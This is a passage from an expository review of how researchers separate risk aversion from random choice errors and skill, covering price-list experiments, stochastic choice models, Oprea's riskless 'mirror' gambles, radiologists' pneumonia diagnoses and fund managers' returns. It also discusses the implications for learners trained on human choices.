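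Low ability could plausibly make people more cautious. The researchers who studied the truck drivers suggested that people with lower scores have only a vague sense of what a gamble is worth to them, and dislike that vagueness. They would then be like a driver who keeps a long gap because they know their reactions are slow. But if this were the main reason for the pattern, less able people should have been more cautious on both Danish lists, and they were bolder on the second. A small effect of this kind could still exist if the bias from mistakes outweighed it.

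In one experiment, the Chilean students made more cautious choices when a second task distracted them. This may not be evidence of a direct effect, because distraction causes mistakes, and Andersson and colleagues argue that the study used lists on which mistakes look like caution.

Dohmen and colleagues also cite a survey in 76 countries that, instead of using price lists, asked people how willing they were to take risks in general. People who rated their own maths skills more highly also said they were more willing to take risks, and the relationship was significant at the 1 per cent level in 55 countries. Their best argument that the link is more than noise is that random errors in people's answers would weaken this pattern, so they cannot have caused it. But people rated themselves on both questions, and confident people may give themselves high ratings on both. People who are good at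 judging risks may also have sound reasons to take more of them, in which case their stated willingness to take risks partly reflects competence.

In the studies that Dohmen and colleagues review, more able people tend to avoid harmful risks outside the laboratory, such as smoking and crime, but take more beneficial ones. A study of 158,044 Finnish men found that those with higher scores on an army intelligence test were more likely to own shares, even after adjustments for wealth and income. Yet the high scorers who invested tended to hold less risky portfolios and earn more for the risk they took. Better decisions explain this combination more easily than a general taste for risk does. Even random error would produce part of the pattern, because a person who chooses at random takes too many bad risks and too few good ones.

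Two meta-analyses reach different conclusions. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) combined 97 studies of gambles in which people could only gain, with 90,723 participants. People with higher cognitive ability were slightly less risk averse (correlation −0.07). Lilleholt found no link in gambles that involved losses. How often the riskier option had at least as high an average payoff did not explain why results differed between the studies of gains, so Lilleholt concluded that the link was probably more than a by-product of random mistakes.

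Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues combined 62 results from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The overall correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.08 to 0.02. They found that the correlation depended strongly on how random choices look in the task. It averaged −0.10 in tasks where random choices look cautious and +0.02 in tasks where they look neither cautious nor risk-seeking. The type of ability test, the number of choices and the presence of a sure payment made little difference.

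Lilleholt's method may have hidden some of the effect of tilt. When a study reported several results for the same people, Lilleholt combined them into one, which would largely cancel the contrast between the two Danish lists. The analysis by Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues also has weaknesses. Their published table classes the German list as one on which random choices look bold, but they explain in the text that the opposite is true. In tasks where random choices should look bold, the average correlation was only +0.01, although mistakes alone should have made it clearly positive.

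A weak link between ability and risk attitude therefore remains possible. Even if Lilleholt's correlation is entirely genuine, ability accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in measured risk aversion. There is much stronger evidence that less able people choose more randomly.

### Learning from people of unequal ability

Everyday choices can be as lopsided as those in price lists. Suppose a bank trains a financial assistant on its customers' past choices between a savings account and a share fund, and the fund would have suited most of them better. Customers who choose carelessly will pick the savings account more often than they would on reflection. If the assistant is built on the assumption that everyone is equally careful, it will infer that these customers are more risk-averse than the rest. It will then steer them towards savings, repeating their mistakes as if they were preferences.

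In other settings, random mistakes look like risk seeking. On a winding road, most opportunities to overtake are bad. Suppose two drivers have the same risk attitude and would both overtake at one opportunity in ten if they chose carefully. If one of them randomly flips 20 per cent of these decisions, that driver will overtake at an average of 2.6 opportunities in ten, and a learner that ignores the difference in noise will infer that the driver is risk-seeking. More data from the same road will only make the learner more confident in this error.

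A better training set would include choices where caution is clearly right and others where it is clearly wrong, with enough of both from each person to estimate that person's noise. A few choices like the last row of Holt and Laury's list would also help, because taking $2.00 over $3.85 is a mistake at any level of risk aversion. But these choices may understate how often people make mistakes, since people probably make fewer when the right answer is obvious. If the learner has too few choices from each person, it can estimate noise for groups instead, using characteristics such as education, as the Danish studies did.

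These remedies work best when people know the odds, as they did in the Danish experiments. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to judge the odds themselves, and consistent errors of judgement, like the overconfident trader's, do not show up as noise in tests of consistency.

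## How the assumed model of error changes the inferred risk appetite

Estimating risk attitude and decision noise together requires a formula for how people make mistakes. Economists disagree about which formula to use, and different formulas can give very different values of γ for the same choices. The formula also affects how much of a person's caution counts as a mistake.

### Noise added to utility

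The usual formula is softmax choice, with each option valued at its expected utility. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; final version 2018) shows that this formula can imply that more cautious people gamble more often. In its example, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of $1 and a 10 per cent chance of $60. The gamble pays $6.90 on average, and anyone with a γ above about 0.19 prefers the $5. More cautious people should take the gamble less often, but with λ = 1 the formula's predicted chance of taking it falls only until γ reaches 0.75, and then rises.

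| γ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | How often the person takes it over $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.32 | $3.89 | 33% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 23% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 44% |

Someone who takes the gamble a third of the time could therefore have a γ of 0.32, which makes the gamble worth $3.89 to them, or a γ of 2, which makes it worth only $1.11. Watching them repeat the same choice any number of times would not show which γ is right.

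The scale of the utility function causes the problem. With γ = 2, every amount from $1 upwards has a utility between −1 and 0, so no two options can differ by more than one unit. With γ = 5, they can differ by at most a quarter of a unit. If λ stays the same, the noise outweighs these small differences and the choice probabilities approach 50/50. The shrinking differences don't reflect how cautious people behave, since multiplying a utility function by any positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Recording the prizes in cents instead of dollars also lowers the turning point from 0.75 to about 0.34. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that as the prizes grow, the turning point approaches 0.19, the level at which the two options are equally good.

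They prove that the problem extends beyond this gamble and softmax to every pair of gambles that cautious and bold people rank differently, if researchers use either of the two standard families of utility function and add independent noise of a fixed size. One Danish experiment used the prizes from Holt and Laury's list multiplied by 1,000, in crowns. In the row with even odds, people with a γ above 0.15 should prefer the safe option, but the turning point is only 0.29, and many ordinary people are more cautious than that.

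Apesteguia and Ballester used the choices of 253 people in that experiment to compare the usual formula with one that avoids the problem. The usual formula gave a γ of 0.66 and the alternative gave 0.75. Among the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The usual formula made people look less averse to risk than the alternative did, and the gap was larger for the most cautious participants.

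The problem is less severe if researchers fit a separate noise level for each person, because λ can then change to offset the shrinking scale. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, compared the two approaches on data from the same experiment. Their estimates of γ fell in a narrow range when they assumed that everyone was equally noisy, but spread out and mostly agreed with those from other models when they let the noise differ between people. A learner that pools many demonstrators and gives them all the same λ, which is convenient when each supplies little data, would face the more severe problem.

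### Moving or rescaling the noise

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend letting γ itself vary at random from one choice to the next. In this random-parameter model, a person draws a slightly different γ each time and then chooses without error. In the example, the person takes the gamble whenever the draw falls below 0.19. If the noise in γ follows a logistic distribution, the probability is

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(γ − 0.19)))

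where γ is the person's typical level and λ now measures how steady it is. This always falls as γ rises. With λ = 5, someone with a γ of 0.32 takes the gamble 34 per cent of the time, while someone with a γ of 2 almost never does.

The model cannot explain why some participants choose $2.00 over $3.85, since no value of γ would make a person prefer the smaller sum. To account for such mistakes, researchers usually add a "tremble", a small chance that the person picks an option at random.

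Wilcox (2011) keeps the noise in utility but corrects the scale. The contextual utility model, proposed in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, divides the difference in expected utility by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst prizes on offer, which are $60 and $1 in the example. The advantage of the certain $5 is 3 per cent of this range for someone with a γ of 0.32 and 71 per cent for someone with a γ of 2, so the more cautious person now gambles much less often. In one data set, Wilcox found that the model explained choices at least as well as its rivals and predicted new ones especially well. Apesteguia and Ballester object that it can still fail when the gambles involve more than three different prizes.

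Keffert and Schweizer doubt that the chance of a risky choice should always fall as risk aversion rises. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of $10 or $100, and another is the same except that a second coin toss replaces the $100 with either $50 or $150. Both average $55, and any risk-averse person prefers the first. With γ = 1, the first gamble's certainty equivalent is about $2.20 higher. With γ = 5, the difference is a fifth of a cent, because an extremely cautious person thinks almost entirely about the $10, which both gambles share. Such a person might reasonably choose between them carelessly. A random-parameter model rules this out, because its predictions depend on which option a person prefers but not on how strongly.

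They suggest measuring the strength of a preference in money. When one option is certain, applying softmax to certainty equivalents instead of utilities is enough. In the $5 example with λ = 1, someone with a γ of 0.32 would then gamble 25 per cent of the time, and someone with a γ of 2 only 2 per cent. When both options are risky, this method can still give badly wrong results with the constant-relative-risk-aversion function. For that case, Keffert and Schweizer propose a more elaborate measure, the sum that would make the worse gamble as attractive as the better one.

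### Limited effort

None of these models explains why a person would be careful with some choices and careless with others. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, start from the idea that people may not think a choice is worth much thought. In their model, the probability that someone takes the riskier of two options is

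P(risky) = E · Φ((γ* − γ)/σ) + (1 − E) · ½

E is the probability that the person makes enough effort to choose the option they prefer. Otherwise they choose at random. E rises when more is at stake and falls when the choice is complicated or the person is tired. The middle term is a random-parameter model, in which γ* is the risk aversion at which the two options are equally good, σ is how much the person's γ fluctuates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

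Inattention and a fluctuating γ produce different errors. A small fluctuation in γ can reverse a choice only when the two options are almost equally attractive, whereas an inattentive person also gets easy choices wrong. When one option is better at every level of risk aversion, only inattention can explain choosing the other, so these choices are particularly informative.

Belzil and Jagelka applied the model to 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school, each of whom made 55 choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The experimenters then paid each student for one choice picked at random. Thirty of the choices came from lists like Holt and Laury's, in which only the odds change from row to row. The other 25 came from more complex lists, in which the average payoff and the spread of payoffs changed together and no row had an obvious answer. Just over 10 per cent of students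 switched back and forth on the simpler lists, but two-thirds did on the complex ones.

On the simpler lists, the median student made enough effort almost every time, and the median γ was 0.68 whether or not the model allowed for inattention. On the complex lists, the median student made enough effort only about 60 per cent of the time. The median γ for these lists was 0.91 when the model ignored inattention and 0.60 when it allowed for it, so the uncorrected figure was about 50 per cent too high. The correction brought the results from the two kinds of list much closer together. This is good evidence for the correction, because the same students should have had roughly the same risk attitude on both.

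The estimates of γ were too high because most of these students should have preferred the riskier option in most of the complex choices, so random answers made them look more cautious than they were. The bias was largest for inattentive students whose corrected γ indicated that they were willing to take risks.

An error of this size could affect real decisions, since Dutch law now requires pension funds to measure their members' risk preferences. Under Merton's rule, a fund that used a γ of 0.91 when the true value was 0.60 would hold about a third less in shares than the member wanted. A real fund would also have to allow for the member's other wealth, but that would not remove the bias.

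Allowing for effort also made the choice of where to put the noise matter less. The random-parameter model had given higher values of γ than the model with noise added to utility, but once effort was included, the two gave nearly the same distribution, differing only for very cautious students. Most of the apparent noise had come from inattention, and the median student's γ hardly fluctuated. The utility model still had its turning point, but because so little noise remained, it had moved to levels of γ that were rare in the sample.

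Belzil and Jagelka then tested their estimates on five decisions they had held back, each a choice among six gambles. The γ implied by a student's choice, taken at face value, was only loosely related to the γ estimated from the paired choices. Correcting for the student's expected inattention roughly doubled the share of variation explained.

### Effort and test scores

The students had also taken a numeracy test with no consequences for them. Students whose estimated effort in the gambling tasks was one standard deviation higher scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on the test, after adjustments for personality, sex, risk attitude and self-rated ability in maths and other skills. Their school grades, which mattered a lot to them, were 0.09 standard deviations higher. Belzil and Jagelka calculate that if effort rose by one standard deviation across a middle-ranking country, the country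 would climb about nine places in an international maths ranking of 38 countries.

They interpret this as evidence of a general tendency to try hard when little is at stake, but it could partly reflect ability. The model measures effort relative to how difficult the person finds the task, so it can't distinguish a student who tries hard but struggles with the arithmetic from one who can do it but doesn't bother. The adjustments relied on students' own ratings of their skills, which are a poor substitute for a test. If effort were the main explanation, its link with the numeracy test should be clearly stronger than its link with grades, but the two figures are too close to show that, given standard errors of 0.03 and 0.02.

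A learner can infer little about what a person wants from a random answer, whether it came from boredom or from difficulty. The distinction matters more to someone collecting the data, who could pay bored demonstrators more but would have to simplify the choices for those who are struggling.

### Imprecise perception

The models so far assume that people know exactly how much each option pays. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford (2021) propose that the mind registers amounts of money imprecisely, much as it does distance or brightness. A person then chooses as well as they can by combining this imprecise impression with a sense of what amounts are typical. Under this theory, someone can look risk-averse even if they only want as much money as possible on average.

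Suppose that amounts vary on a logarithmic scale, so that going from $10 to $20 is the same size of step as going from $20 to $40. Let σ² be the variance of the amounts the person is used to, and ν² the variance of the error in perceiving them. The best estimate gives the impression a weight of

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

and relies on typical amounts for the rest. If β is 0.8, doubling an amount raises the person's estimate of it by only about 74 per cent (2^0.8 = 1.74). Large prizes therefore seem less impressive than they should.

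Now offer this person a certain sum C or a chance p of a larger sum X, with nothing otherwise. Someone who perceived the amounts exactly and cared only about the average would be indifferent when X/C = 1/p. The imprecise person is equally likely to choose either option when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)

With even odds and a β of 0.8, X has to be 2.38 times C. The person needs a prize of about $23.80 to give up a certain $10, even though a $20 prize would give the gamble an expected value of $10. An economist who assumed perfect perception and a curved utility function would infer a γ of 0.2 from the same behaviour. For gambles of this kind, the apparent γ is always 1 − β.

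The formula depends only on the ratio of the two amounts, so the person is just as cautious about $10 as about $10,000. This avoids Rabin's problem, in which caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones.

Belzil and Jagelka point out that the theory predicts that people who perceive amounts less precisely should choose more randomly and also appear more risk-averse. The Danish experiments offer little support for this, since people with lower puzzle scores made noisier choices but appeared less risk-averse than others on one of the two lists. If imprecise perception made them more cautious on that list, other mistakes must have outweighed that effect.

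Belzil and Jagelka also doubt that people misperceive clearly stated sums of ordinary size. They think it more likely that people are unsure of their own preferences, and they interpret the fluctuations in γ this way. But they acknowledge that, under reasonable assumptions, noise in perceived payoffs and noise in preferences produce the same choice probabilities. In that case, choices alone could not settle the disagreement.

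### Riskless copies of gambles

Another way to look for errors of calculation is to remove the risk and see whether the apparent risk attitude remains. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, did this with sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes each held $25 and ten were empty. In the ordinary version, a computer would open one box at random and pay the participant what was inside. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the participant would receive the average of all 100 boxes, so valuing it at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

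Participants valued 12 such gambles and their mirrors. In the gambles, they valued a likely gain at less than its average, as cautious people would, but an unlikely gain at more than its average. With losses, they did the reverse. Economists often explain this pattern by saying that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. But the pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors, which involve no probabilities. Apparent aversion to losses was about 80 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles.

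The participants who made the largest errors with mirrors also tended to depart furthest from the average with gambles (a correlation of 0.68). Only 14 per cent showed the pattern for gambles but not for mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what economists have taken for attitudes to risk is a response to the difficulty of valuing a gamble. Changing how participants stated their values had roughly four times the effect of removing the risk, which also suggests that many relied on crude rules of thumb.

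The main criticism is that many participants may not have understood the mirrors. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, re-analysed the data and found that 75 per cent had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Those participants chose plainly inferior options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies had. Among the quarter who made no errors, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct or nearly so, while the median valuation of the gambles still showed the usual pattern. Participants who thought that a mirror paid out like a gamble would value the two alike, which would help to produce the correlation between them.

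*Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, by Oprea, argues that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people received corrections. Excluding everyone who made even one error would therefore remove many who understood the rules by the time the experiment began. Oprea also objects to the use of medians. Among participants who made no errors, the average value they gave the mirrors still differed significantly from the correct one in every task that tested the pattern. About three-quarters of the departures were in the expected direction, and valuations of mirrors and gambles remained strongly correlated.

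Both sides' figures can be right, because the median will be correct and the average wrong if more than half of the careful participants value a mirror correctly and most of the rest err in the same direction. The careful participants' results suggest that some people make these mistakes even when there is no risk, but that the typical person who understands the task responds to risk itself. The figure of 97 per cent is therefore probably too high for people who understand the task.

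The two sides also disagree about what the experiment was meant to show. Uri Simonsohn complains on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that Oprea does not explain how complexity would produce this particular pattern. Oprea answers, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, that the experiment was not meant to reject prospect theory, the best-known account of the pattern. On this view, the theory can describe people's choices well without showing whether those choices reflect what people want or mistakes they make.

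### Caution that a better calculator need not copy

What a learner trained on these choices should do depends on why the person is cautious. Suppose the person will give up a certain $10 for an even chance at a prize only if the prize is at least $23.80, and the prize on offer is $22. If the person has a curved utility function, a learner acting for them should decline the gamble, as they would. If they want the highest average but perceive amounts imprecisely, a learner that reads the numbers exactly should accept, because the gamble is worth $11 on average and the learner doesn't have the imprecision that made caution sensible for the person.

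Oprea similarly argues that governments should not design policies around patterns that are really mistakes. The models that add noise to utility divide behaviour into preferences, which a policymaker can try to satisfy, and errors, which a policymaker can ignore. Keffert and Schweizer regard this as an advantage. But the division depends on the model. A standard utility model would attribute all of this person's caution to γ, and a learner that used it would preserve the caution as a preference.

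Researchers could learn more about the person by making a gamble easier to evaluate and checking whether the caution fades, although Oprea warns that it is hard to know whether such a change has really made the problem easy. Mirrors avoid that difficulty, but a person may make different mistakes when the risk is real.

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are that they made the right choice. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* discusses an experiment by Bernheim and colleagues (2026) that tested whether people's doubts about their choices reliably identify mistakes. Someone who has just chosen a gamble may misread the question as being about how sure they are of winning. A learner that treated such answers as doubt about the choice could mistake a well-considered risk for a careless one.

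## Using outcomes to separate judgement from caution

An observer who sees how a person's choices turned out can learn more than one who sees only the choices. Suppose two doctors have equally sick patients and both diagnose pneumonia in 10 of every 100. If one sends home one patient in 100 with untreated pneumonia and the other sends home three, the second doctor is worse at telling who is ill. Economists have used this idea to separate doctors' judgement from their preferences, and a related one for fund managers, whose results depend much more on luck.

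### ROC curves

A doctor diagnosing pneumonia can miss a case and leave a sick patient untreated, or raise a false alarm and give antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. Doctors who demand less evidence before making a diagnosis will have fewer misses but more false alarms.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off. The vertical axis is the share of sick patients the doctor diagnoses, and the horizontal axis is the share of healthy patients the doctor wrongly diagnoses. A doctor who diagnoses nobody is at the bottom left corner, and one who diagnoses everybody is at the top right. The curve between these corners shows every result the doctor could achieve by requiring more or less evidence before making a diagnosis.

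Judgement determines which curve a doctor is on. Someone who diagnosed patients at random would diagnose the same share of sick and healthy patients, so their curve would be a straight diagonal line. Better judgement bends the curve towards the top left corner, where a doctor would catch every sick patient with no false alarms. Preferences determine the point on the curve, because a doctor more worried about misses will accept more false alarms to avoid them.

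In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) use this framework to test whether doctors differ in skill. If two equally skilled doctors see similar patients, the one who makes more diagnoses should not have more misses, since each extra diagnosis either catches a sick patient or mislabels a healthy one. A hundred extra diagnoses should therefore reduce misses by between zero and 100. If the doctor who diagnoses more also misses more, the two cannot be on the same curve.

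### The best cutoff

Let p be the share of patients who have pneumonia, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. After seeing an X-ray, the doctor believes that the patient has pneumonia with probability q. Diagnosing the patient has an average cost of (1 − q)F, and sending them home has an average cost of qM. The doctor should therefore diagnose when

q/(1 − q) > F/M

By Bayes' rule, q/(1 − q) equals the odds before the X-ray, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the X-ray would be to look this way if the patient had pneumonia than if they did not. The rule becomes

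likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × F/M

Chan and colleagues estimate that 5.1 per cent of the at-risk patients in their study had pneumonia, which makes the prior odds against it 18.6 to 1. They also estimate that the average radiologist treats a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. That radiologist should diagnose pneumonia when the likelihood ratio is above 2.8, which means the chance of pneumonia is above 13 per cent. The likelihood ratio at the cutoff is the slope of the ROC curve at the radiologist's chosen point. An observer who knows the curve and the point can therefore work out how much worse the radiologist considers a miss than a false alarm.

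Skilled and unskilled radiologists with the same preferences require the same likelihood ratio to diagnose pneumonia, but they will find that different X-rays meet it. An expert may recognise a faint shadow as an old scar, while a less able colleague may think there is a 15 per cent chance that it is pneumonia and should then diagnose it.

In the model that Chan and colleagues use, each patient has an underlying severity, which the radiologist perceives with some error. Both the true and the perceived severity follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation, ρ, measures the radiologist's accuracy. Patients have pneumonia if their true severity is above a level s. The best cutoff for perceived severity is

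τ = (s − √(1 − ρ²) · Φ⁻¹(c/(1 + c))) / ρ

where c is the cost ratio M/F and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to three radiologists who all have a cost ratio of 6.71. Each sees 1,000 patients at risk, of whom 51 have pneumonia.

| Accuracy (ρ) | Diagnoses | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 118 | 15 | 82 |
| 0.85 | 110 | 10 | 69 |
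| 0.93 | 95 | 5 | 49 |

The least accurate radiologist makes the most diagnoses and still misses the most patients. An observer who saw only the number of diagnoses, and assumed that all three radiologists had an accuracy of 0.85, would infer a cost ratio of 7.5 for the least accurate and 5.2 for the most accurate. The observer would mistake a difference in accuracy for a difference in caution, and would think the least accurate radiologist was more cautious than the most accurate.

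Lower accuracy can lead to fewer diagnoses. If a radiologist can learn almost nothing from an X-ray and pneumonia is rare, the best policy is to diagnose hardly anyone. With the figures used here, the best diagnosis rate rises with accuracy until ρ reaches about 0.72 and falls after that.

### Radiologists and pneumonia

Chan and colleagues studied emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015. Their main sample contains 4.66 million chest X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. They counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within the next ten days.

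The comparison is fair only if the radiologists had similar patients. Departments usually gave each X-ray to whoever was on call, so patients who came to the same place at similar times should have been assigned to radiologists almost at random. To check this, Chan and colleagues used 77 variables describing the patients and the X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient would receive a diagnosis, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed often. Some small differences remained, so they repeated the analysis in the 44 of 104 local hospital groups where patients' ages did not differ significantly between radiologists.

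Among patients at risk, moving from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raised the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 per cent. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates raised the chance of a miss from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent.

The radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, with about 29 extra misses for every 100 extra diagnoses. If they had been equally skilled, those who diagnosed more should have missed fewer cases or the same number. In the 44 better-balanced groups, the figure was 34 extra misses. Chan and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of adjustments for patient characteristics, and none brought the result close to zero. Another statistical method gave much smaller figures of 8 and 6 extra misses, but these were still positive, which is inconsistent with equal skill.

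Sicker patients do not seem to explain the result. In the 44 groups, the patients' recorded characteristics predicted only about 2 extra misses for every 100 extra diagnoses. If these radiologists differed only in caution, the result would imply, implausibly, that diagnosing pneumonia, and so prescribing antibiotics, makes people more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia.

Chan and colleagues then fitted their model to estimate each radiologist's accuracy and cost ratio. Accuracy averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The cost ratio averaged 6.71 and ranged from 5.60 to 7.91. The average cost ratio has a standard error of 1.69, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 10.

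A simulation compared the importance of skill and preferences by giving all radiologists average skill but letting them keep their own preferences. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39 per cent and variation in miss rates by 78 per cent. Giving everyone average preferences instead reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29 per cent and had no significant effect on variation in miss rates. Preferences therefore help to explain differences in how many patients radiologists treat, but almost none of the differences in how many sick patients go home untreated.

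More accurate radiologists tended to be older and to specialise more in chest X-rays. They also wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them. The model's measure of skill may therefore include effort, as well as how clearly a radiologist explains the findings to the doctor who makes the final decision.

### Unseen false alarms and other assumptions

Once a patient has taken antibiotics, doctors often cannot tell whether the patient ever had pneumonia. Chan and colleagues could therefore observe misses but not false alarms. They inferred the false alarms using random assignment, which implies that every radiologist has the same share p of patients with pneumonia. If p is known, subtracting a radiologist's miss rate from it gives the share of patients whom the radiologist correctly diagnosed with pneumonia. The radiologist's remaining pneumonia diagnoses must be false alarms.

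If a radiologist never diagnosed anyone, their miss rate would equal p, because every sick patient would be a miss. No such radiologist exists in the data, but p must be at least as large as any radiologist's miss rate and no larger than that radiologist's miss rate and diagnosis rate added together. It would equal the lower limit if all of the radiologist's diagnoses were wrong, and the upper limit if they were all right. Chan and colleagues applied these limits to ten groups of radiologists and placed p between 1.5 and 7.4 per cent without relying on the full model. The evidence that skill varies holds for any value in this range.

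The estimates for individual radiologists depend on stronger assumptions. Each radiologist provides only one point, and many ROC curves could pass through it. Chan and colleagues assume normal distributions, which leaves only one possible curve for each point. They get the cost ratio from the slope of that curve, so a different assumption about its shape could change the estimated preferences for the same point.

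They also had to allow for X-rays that had nothing to do with pneumonia, such as those for broken ribs, which they estimated at about a third of all X-rays. They had to allow too for patients who developed pneumonia after the X-ray, which they estimated at 2.6 per cent of the at-risk patients who did not yet have it. Some patients may have gone to a different hospital system when they got worse, which would hide a missed diagnosis, but the main results were similar among patients who mostly used veterans' hospitals.

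The model assumes that radiologists know how accurate they are, which is a more serious problem for separating competence from preferences. Suppose a radiologist with an accuracy of 0.76 diagnoses only 95 patients in 1,000. The radiologist may know their accuracy and consider a miss only 5.1 times as bad as a false alarm. But a radiologist with the same accuracy who wrongly believes it is 0.93, and considers a miss 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, would choose the same cutoff and get the same results.

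Chan and colleagues explored the second explanation by assuming a cost ratio of 6.71 for every radiologist and working out what each would have to believe about their own accuracy. Under this assumption, less skilled radiologists tended to overrate themselves. Records of choices and outcomes can thus show how well people read the evidence, but not whether an unusual cutoff comes from their preferences or from a mistaken view of their own ability.

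The cost ratio also combines risk attitude with beliefs about harm. A radiologist who is indifferent to risk and thinks a miss does 6.71 times as much harm as a false alarm will use the same cutoff as one who puts the ratio of harms at three but is especially averse to severe outcomes. Choices that involve other outcomes could help to distinguish the two, as with the driver who dreads a rear-end collision.

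### Assuming equal skill or equal preferences

Other studies of doctors have simplified the problem by letting only skill or only preferences vary. In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) studied when emergency doctors order a CT scan to look for a blood clot in the lung, using data on 1.9 million visits by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. In their model, a doctor orders a scan when the patient's risk of a clot is above that doctor's own threshold. Outcomes are again one-sided, but here the researchers see whether the patient had a clot only if the doctor ordered a scan.

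The doctors who ordered the most scans found clots in the smallest share of them. Abaluck and colleagues attribute this to very large differences in doctors' thresholds for ordering a scan, and calculate that 84 per cent of doctors order scans whose costs exceed their benefits. They also find that doctors generally give the wrong weight to some risk factors, such as a patient's medical history, and that these errors do more harm than the excess scans.

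Although their model allows for these shared errors, Chan and colleagues point out that it assumes all doctors rank patients in the same order. Differences in skill could produce a similar pattern. In the table of three radiologists, the least accurate makes more diagnoses than the most accurate, and about 30 per cent of them are correct, compared with 48 per cent for the most accurate. The two have identical preferences, but an analyst who assumed equal skill would conclude that the less accurate one had a lower threshold.

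In *Diagnosing Expertise*, Currie and MacLeod (2014) focus on skill instead. They used records of New Jersey births from 1997 to 2006 to estimate how suitable each mother was for a caesarean, based on her medical condition. They then measured how steeply each doctor's chance of operating rose with suitability. In their model, a doctor whose decisions respond only weakly to the mother's condition is poor at diagnosis.

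They estimate that improving a doctor's diagnostic skill by one standard deviation would reduce caesareans by 15.5 per cent among lower-risk mothers and increase them by 5.5 per cent among higher-risk ones. Bad outcomes would fall by 15.3 per cent in the first group and 9.1 per cent in the second. The measure seems to capture skill, because outcomes improve in both groups and a doctor who was merely more willing to operate would do more caesareans in both.

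According to Chan and colleagues, this approach assumes that doctors have the same preferences. Currie and MacLeod attribute a general tendency to operate to factors such as fees and surgical skill, but greater fear of complications in a natural birth could produce the same tendency. Their distinction between diagnosis and surgery is still useful because it separates judgement from execution. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation improvement in surgical skill would raise the caesarean rate by 16.5 per cent among lower-risk mothers, since the operation is safer when the surgeon is more skilled. An observer who ignored surgical skill would mistake this effect for a preference for surgery.

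### Ability and risk aversion among fund managers

A fund manager's average return is a poor guide to ability, because it can take a century of data to distinguish a good trader from a bold one. *The Cross-Section of Managerial Ability, Incentives, and Risk Preferences* (Koijen, 2014) gets more precise estimates by also using how much a fund's returns fluctuate. An earlier version, in *Essays on Asset Pricing* (2008), sets out the derivation.

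The manager can invest in cash, in a benchmark (a share index that anyone can buy) and in an active portfolio of their own choosing, whose returns are unrelated to the benchmark's. Let B be the benchmark's expected gain over cash divided by its volatility, σ, and let A be the same ratio for the active portfolio. A measures the manager's ability. If the manager cares only about the final size of the fund and follows Merton's rule for both investments, then

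beta = B/(γσ)

active risk = A/γ

Beta is how far the fund tends to move when the benchmark moves by 1 per cent, and active risk is the volatility that comes from the manager's own choices. Earning the benchmark's return takes no skill, so B and σ are the same for every manager, and beta determines γ. Multiplying γ by active risk then gives A. The manager's alpha, the average return beyond what the benchmark holding would earn, is A²/γ.

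Suppose the benchmark gains 8 per cent a year over cash with a volatility of 20 per cent, and two managers both have an active risk of 10 per cent. For the first manager, who has a beta of 1, the formulas give a γ of 2, an A of 0.2 and an alpha of 2 per cent. For the second, who has a beta of 0.5, they give a γ of 4, an A of 0.4 and an alpha of 4 per cent. The second manager takes less benchmark risk, which pays everyone equally well, so a general taste for risk cannot explain their large active bets.

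Beta and active risk are much easier to measure than an average return, because every month's movement adds information about them. Koijen used a variant of the model in which managers care about beating the benchmark, and simulated three years of monthly returns for managers with a true alpha of 0.8 per cent. In 80 per cent of the simulations, Koijen's method estimated alpha at between about 0.5 and 1.1 per cent. The corresponding range for the standard method, which relies on average returns, was −2.2 to 3.9 per cent.

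This precision depends on managers knowing their own ability. If the second manager's true A were 0.2 but they believed it was 0.4, they would be like the overconfident trader, and the formulas would give them an alpha of 4 per cent when it was really 2 per cent.

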